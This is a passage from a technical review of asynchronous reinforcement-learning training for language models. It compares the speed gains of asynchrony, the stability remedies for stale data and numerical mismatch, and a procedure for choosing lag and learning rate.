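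The method that works best in a small experiment may also not be the best one for a large run. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* includes a simulation in which a policy chooses a sequence of ones and zeros and succeeds if enough of them are ones. With small batches, capping whole-answer weights worked better than leaving them exact, because it reduced noise. With batches of 128 or more, exact weights worked better. Token-level weights got worse as the lag increased, whatever the batch size.

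This agrees with the theory that larger batches average out noise but not bias. The simulated task is much simpler than generating text, so it cannot show where the change would occur for a language model, but it suggests that developers should repeat a comparison at the batch size of the planned run.

### Cure or delay

The evidence for a lasting fix is strongest for the specific numerical faults. GLM-5's training failed within a few steps with the wrong kernel, and Composer 2's failed within about a hundred steps with approximate division. Both developers corrected the fault and finished training their models. Those production runs almost certainly lasted much longer than the failed ones, so the corrections did more than postpone the failure by a few steps.

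The large runs don't settle whether the remedies for old data hold. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Beam show that training can continue for a long time with some lag, but neither developer reports when the run would have failed without its remedy, so nobody can calculate how much longer the remedy made it last. Beam's steady gradient is encouraging, because we might expect a visible trend if the remedy were only slowing a growing instability. But Xu and colleagues saw a warning only about 40 steps before one of their collapses, so a steady gradient doesn't rule out a later collapse.

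Beam's average lag was also modest. In a small test at a lag of 12, *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* found that token-level caps, token-level masking and whole-answer caps could all delay a collapse, but every method eventually failed. How long they lasted depended heavily on the chosen thresholds. The test used Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harder problems. Huang and colleagues used the same Qwen model, grade-school problems and lag, so part of this result may not be independent of theirs. Still, a remedy could work at Beam's lag and fail at 12, and the large runs would not show it.

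In a proper test, researchers would first train the uncorrected version with several random seeds to measure when it fails. They would then train the corrected version with the same seeds, data, batch size and learning rate, and continue well past the latest uncorrected failure. If the uncorrected runs all fail by update 150, a corrected run that reaches update 1,500 without failing shows that the remedy delays failure by at least a factor of ten, compared with only about 2.7 if the run is stopped at update 400.

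The test needs several seeds because a single run may succeed by luck. If a recipe collapsed in half of all runs, three runs would all survive one time in eight, and five runs one time in 32. A developer's report usually describes the run that produced the released model, so it is even weaker evidence than one run chosen at random. Researchers should also count every restart and keep the problems and the learning rate fixed, since changing either could hide a collapse.

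Repeating the test at several lags would help show whether a remedy prevents collapse or only delays it. A remedy that only delays collapse should multiply the time to collapse by a similar factor at each lag. If the remedy instead extends the range of lags at which training is stable, there should be some lags at which the uncorrected model always collapses and the corrected one never does. Song and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that a lower learning rate could prevent a collapse and not just postpone it.

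Developers cannot repeat a run of Beam's size with five seeds. They could instead take a saved copy from late in the run and train two versions of it for a few hundred updates, one with the remedy and one without. Even a version that used 5 per cent of Beam's computing time would need about 350,000 GPU-hours, so they might have to use a smaller model from the same family. If only the version without the remedy collapsed, the remedy was still necessary at that point in the run. If neither collapsed, the developers would have to train both for longer, because the version without the remedy might need more time to collapse.

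## How much speed asynchrony buys and what stability costs

Synchronous training avoids stale data, so asynchrony is worth its risks only if it saves enough time. The time saved depends on how much rollout lengths vary and how well the synchronous system already uses its processors.

### An example of idle time

Suppose eight processors each generate one rollout. Seven of the rollouts take 2 minutes each and the eighth takes 10. A separate trainer then needs 2 minutes for the update. In synchronous training, the seven fast processors wait 8 minutes for the slow one, and then all eight wait for the trainer. A cycle takes 12 minutes, so the eight processors have 96 processor-minutes available, but they spend only 24 generating text. They are idle 75 per cent of the time, and the trainer is idle 83 per cent.

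In asynchronous training, each processor starts a new rollout as soon as it finishes the last one. Rollouts take 3 minutes on average, so the eight processors finish eight every 3 minutes. The trainer can keep up, so the system makes four times as many updates per hour.

A cap on the lag gives up part of this gain. The slow rollout takes 10 minutes to generate and 2 more to train on. With a maximum lag of $k$, at most $k$ updates can finish before the one that uses this rollout, so $k+1$ updates must take at least 12 minutes. The time per update is therefore at least

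$$\max\left(\frac{12}{k+1},\ 3\right) \text{ minutes.}$$

| Maximum lag | Shortest time per update | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 12 minutes | none |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 3 times |
| 3 or more | 3 minutes | 4 times |

At a lag of 3, the generating processors no longer have to wait. Any further lag makes the data older without making training faster.

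Real systems usually gain less. A GPU generates many rollouts at once, and a slow rollout speeds up somewhat when the others on the same GPU have finished. Developers can also reduce the waiting without using older data. NVIDIA (2026) points out that GPUs with the same number of rollouts don't have the same amount of work, and the training software that LMSYS (2026) describes sends new tasks to the least busy processors. But even with perfect balancing, a synchronous cycle can't be shorter than its slowest rollout. According to Marek and Ryabinin, some programming tasks finish in minutes while others take hours or days, so a synchronous system might make only one update a day.

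### Measured gains

Published speed-ups use different baselines. In a summary of earlier systems, *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL trains up to 2.77 times as fast but doesn't name the system it was compared with. *Periodic Asynchrony* reports that, on eight GPUs, AReaL processed 2.18 times as many training tokens per second as the widely used library verl did when running synchronously.

Huang and colleagues compared their method, VCPO, with synchronous training on three tasks. Shen and colleagues report that REINFORCE Zero completed 2.40 times as many training steps per hour as synchronous training with aligned kernels.

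| System | Task and lag | Measure | Gain over synchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | Grade-school mathematics, maximum lag 1 | Tokens per second | 2.18 times |
| VCPO | Arithmetic puzzles, maximum lag 10 | GPU-hours for 400 steps | 1.60 times (89.6 instead of 143.2) |
| VCPO | Competition mathematics, maximum lag 10 | GPU-hours for 400 steps | 1.45 times (92.8 instead of 134.4) |
| VCPO | Tool use, maximum lag 2 | Hours to match the best synchronous accuracy | 2.5 times (about 42 instead of 105) |
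| REINFORCE Zero | Identical arithmetic in both systems | Steps per hour | 2.40 times |

VCPO's largest speed-up came at the smallest lag, because the tool-use rollouts were much longer and left more idle time to recover. Huang and colleagues found no further speed-up beyond a lag of 10. VCPO can tolerate a lag of 128, but on these tasks that would make training no faster than a lag of 10.

The synchronous baseline for REINFORCE Zero also used aligned kernels, which lengthen each step. If alignment makes a synchronous step 10 per cent longer, the speedup over ordinary synchronous training is about 2.2 times instead of 2.40.

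### Faster steps and faster learning

Throughput counts how many tokens or updates a system processes per hour. Developers care more about how long the model takes to reach a given accuracy, which also depends on how much it learns from each update:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{time per synchronous update}}{\text{time per asynchronous update}} \times \frac{\text{synchronous updates needed}}{\text{asynchronous updates needed}}.$$

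If an asynchronous system makes updates 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous one but needs 1.5 times as many, it reaches the target only 1.6 times as fast.

In VCPO's tool-use test, the asynchronous run needed fewer steps than the synchronous run, 220 instead of 300, and each step took about 11.5 minutes instead of about 21. The faster steps alone gave a 1.83-fold speedup, and the smaller number of steps raised it to 2.5-fold. Stale data is unlikely to be why the run needed fewer steps. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards, which may have helped, and chance may have played a part. The benchmark, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so the step at which a run first reaches a target score can vary a lot.

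Other comparisons show the opposite. In the experiments of Li, Ling and colleagues, unfiltered asynchronous training ran steps 3.7 times as fast as synchronous training, but on single-turn mathematics it did not reach the synchronous run's best accuracy within 300 steps. If more steps would not get it there, the faster steps do not shorten the time to that accuracy.

AReaL's result in *Periodic Asynchrony* has the same problem. Its model solved 68.1 per cent of the test problems, while verl's solved 78.2 per cent. *Periodic Asynchrony* suggests that off-policy data may explain the gap. But the maximum lag was only 1, and AReaL's developers found no measurable loss at that lag with decoupled PPO, so the settings may have mattered more than the age of the data.

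### Overlapping the stages without stale data

Periodic asynchrony recovers some of the idle time and keeps all the data on-policy. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Wait until the queue of finished rollouts is empty, then copy the current weights to the generating program.
2. Start generating the whole batch with those weights.
3. As each rollout finishes, compute its gradient and add it to a running total, while the other rollouts continue.
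4. When the trainer has processed the whole batch, make one update from the total.

No weights change during a cycle, so the same policy generates every rollout. The order in which the rollouts finish doesn't matter, because the update is a sum over them. Apart from rounding, the update is therefore identical to the synchronous one, and the developer doesn't need to change the learning algorithm. This doesn't remove the numerical mismatch between the two programs.

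If generation takes $T_{\text{gen}}$ and training takes $T_{\text{train}}$, the speed-up is approximately

$$\frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{\max(T_{\text{gen}}, T_{\text{train}})} \le 2.$$

The speedup reaches 2 times only when both stages take equally long. In the example above, generation takes 10 minutes and training takes 2, so the speedup is at most 1.2 times, compared with 4 times for asynchronous training with a lag of 3. Periodic asynchrony hides the training time but still waits for the slowest rollout.

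*Periodic Asynchrony* compares its method with a synchronous version of the same system and with verl. The first three tests ran on Huawei NPUs and the last on GPUs.

| Model | Gain over its own synchronous version | Gain over verl |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.92 times | 1.24 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.66 times | 1.61 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 times | 2.62 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.40 times | 3.09 times |

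The synchronous version uses separate processors for generation and training, so one group is always idle. Verl uses the same processors for both stages in turn. With Qwen3-8B, the synchronous version was a third slower than verl, so much of the 1.92-fold gain only recovered time lost to that separation. Asynchronous systems usually keep the two stages on separate processors too, so a speed-up over their own synchronous version can mislead in the same way.

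The large gain over verl with Qwen2.5-7B depends on another improvement, processing each prompt only once for all its answers. Without it, the asynchronous version ran at less than a third of verl's speed. In the last test, the asynchronous version also used a larger share of the GPUs for training, so the 2.40-fold gain doesn't come from the schedule alone.

Accuracy was similar to that of synchronous training, as the theory predicts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 per cent with periodic asynchrony and 76.9 per cent with synchronous training. Periodic asynchrony is therefore a good choice when rollouts have similar lengths and the two stages take about equally long. On long tasks with a few very slow rollouts, most of the idle time remains.

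### The price of identical arithmetic

If numerical mismatch causes most collapses, developers can make training more stable by aligning the two programs, without giving up asynchrony. In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin called completely eliminating the mismatch impractical because it would make generation much less efficient. They note that batch-invariant kernels take extensive engineering work and use GPUs less fully.

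Measurements from the following month contradict the claim about efficiency, at least for one large model. Shen and colleagues report that exact agreement reduced rollout throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 8.7 per cent. At that rate, generating the same text takes about 9.5 per cent longer. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they report that the generation step was within 10 per cent of the fast baseline.

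The overhead appears to have fallen quickly. In November 2025, the demonstration by vLLM (2025) and TorchTitan ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a single machine, without the compiler normally used to speed up such programs. In August 2026, Jiang reported a 25 per cent overhead for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on one machine with eight GPUs. The DeepSeek figures followed in October and November. These numbers do not form a strict trend, because Jiang measured complete training steps, Shen and colleagues measured only generation, and they used different models and software.

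The engineering work is also becoming easier. Shen and colleagues now give an AI agent a set of instructions for aligning each new model.

Marek and Ryabinin are still right to count stale weights as a source of mismatch, and identical kernels cannot remove that source from an asynchronous run. Requiring exact agreement also prevents a developer from generating text more cheaply at a lower precision than the trainer uses. *s³* (2026), a paper on training teams of cooperating agents, describes a system that generates most rollouts with 8-bit weights and trains with 16-bit calculations, so the generator and trainer cannot agree exactly. The system caps the lag at four updates, masks tokens with extreme importance weights, and adds score centering to cancel the remaining drift.

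Corrections in the objective also take time. VCPO's baseline needs the size of each answer's gradient, and computing it the obvious way would double the time per step. Huang and colleagues reduced the added time to 19 per cent, with 14 per cent more memory. For their model, this correction may have added more time than exact agreement adds on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

If generation sets the pace of a four-week run like Beam's, a 9.5 per cent slowdown adds between two and three days. The extra time is worthwhile if it prevents a collapse that would waste a week, but not if the run would have been stable anyway.

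### Choosing the lag and the learning rate

A simple calculation shows how much risk a speed-up can justify. Suppose an asynchronous run is $s$ times as fast as a synchronous one, each attempt collapses with probability $p$, and a collapse wastes the whole attempt. On average, the developer needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts. Asynchrony then saves time as long as

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

For a speed-up of 2.5 the limit is 60 per cent, and for 1.45 it is 31 per cent. Saved copies of the model reduce the work lost in a collapse, which raises these limits. But repeated attempts are rarely independent. When Song and colleagues trained a model with three random seeds per setting, each setting either failed every time or survived every time. After a failure, the developer therefore has to change the lag or the learning rate instead of repeating the same setting.

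Song and colleagues found that stability depends on the product of lag and learning rate, so a developer who raises one may have to lower the other. In the idle-time example, going from a lag of 1 to a lag of 3 doubles the number of updates per hour. If the learning rate can stay the same, the model may learn up to twice as fast. But if the run was already close to the stability limit, the developer has to cut the learning rate to a third. The weights then move only two thirds as far per hour as before, so the extra lag slows training. More lag helps only as long as the learning rate that works best on fresh data remains safe.

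The following procedure applies these results. It is an inference from them, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Find a good learning rate in a short synchronous run. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, a guide to a training library, likewise recommends asynchrony only after synchronous training has worked. Record the effective sample size as well.
2. Time a few updates at lags of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and choose the smallest lag beyond which updates hardly get faster.
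3. Train briefly at that lag, compare the effective sample size with the synchronous value, and lower the learning rate by the square-root rule that Huang and colleagues use in VCPO.
4. If the lower learning rate costs more than the last increase in lag gained, go back to the smaller lag.

The planned length of the run determines how much testing these settings need. A run of 5,000 updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ has a cumulative learning rate of 0.0025. A test run with the same lag and twice the learning rate reaches that total in 2,500 updates and doubles the product of lag and learning rate. If the test run is stable, the planned run has a safety margin by both measures. If it collapses, the planned run may still be safe, because the higher learning rate could have caused the failure even with fresh data.

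A very short run can finish before an unstable setting causes a collapse. The Llama models of Song and colleagues that collapsed at about update 320 would have finished a run of 200 updates without collapsing. Cutting the learning rate by a fifth was enough to keep the larger model stable, whereas reaching 1,000 updates would have required a cut of more than two thirds if a lower rate only delayed the collapse proportionally. For a long run, it is therefore better to look for the stability limit and keep the learning rate below it than to lower the rate in proportion to the planned length.
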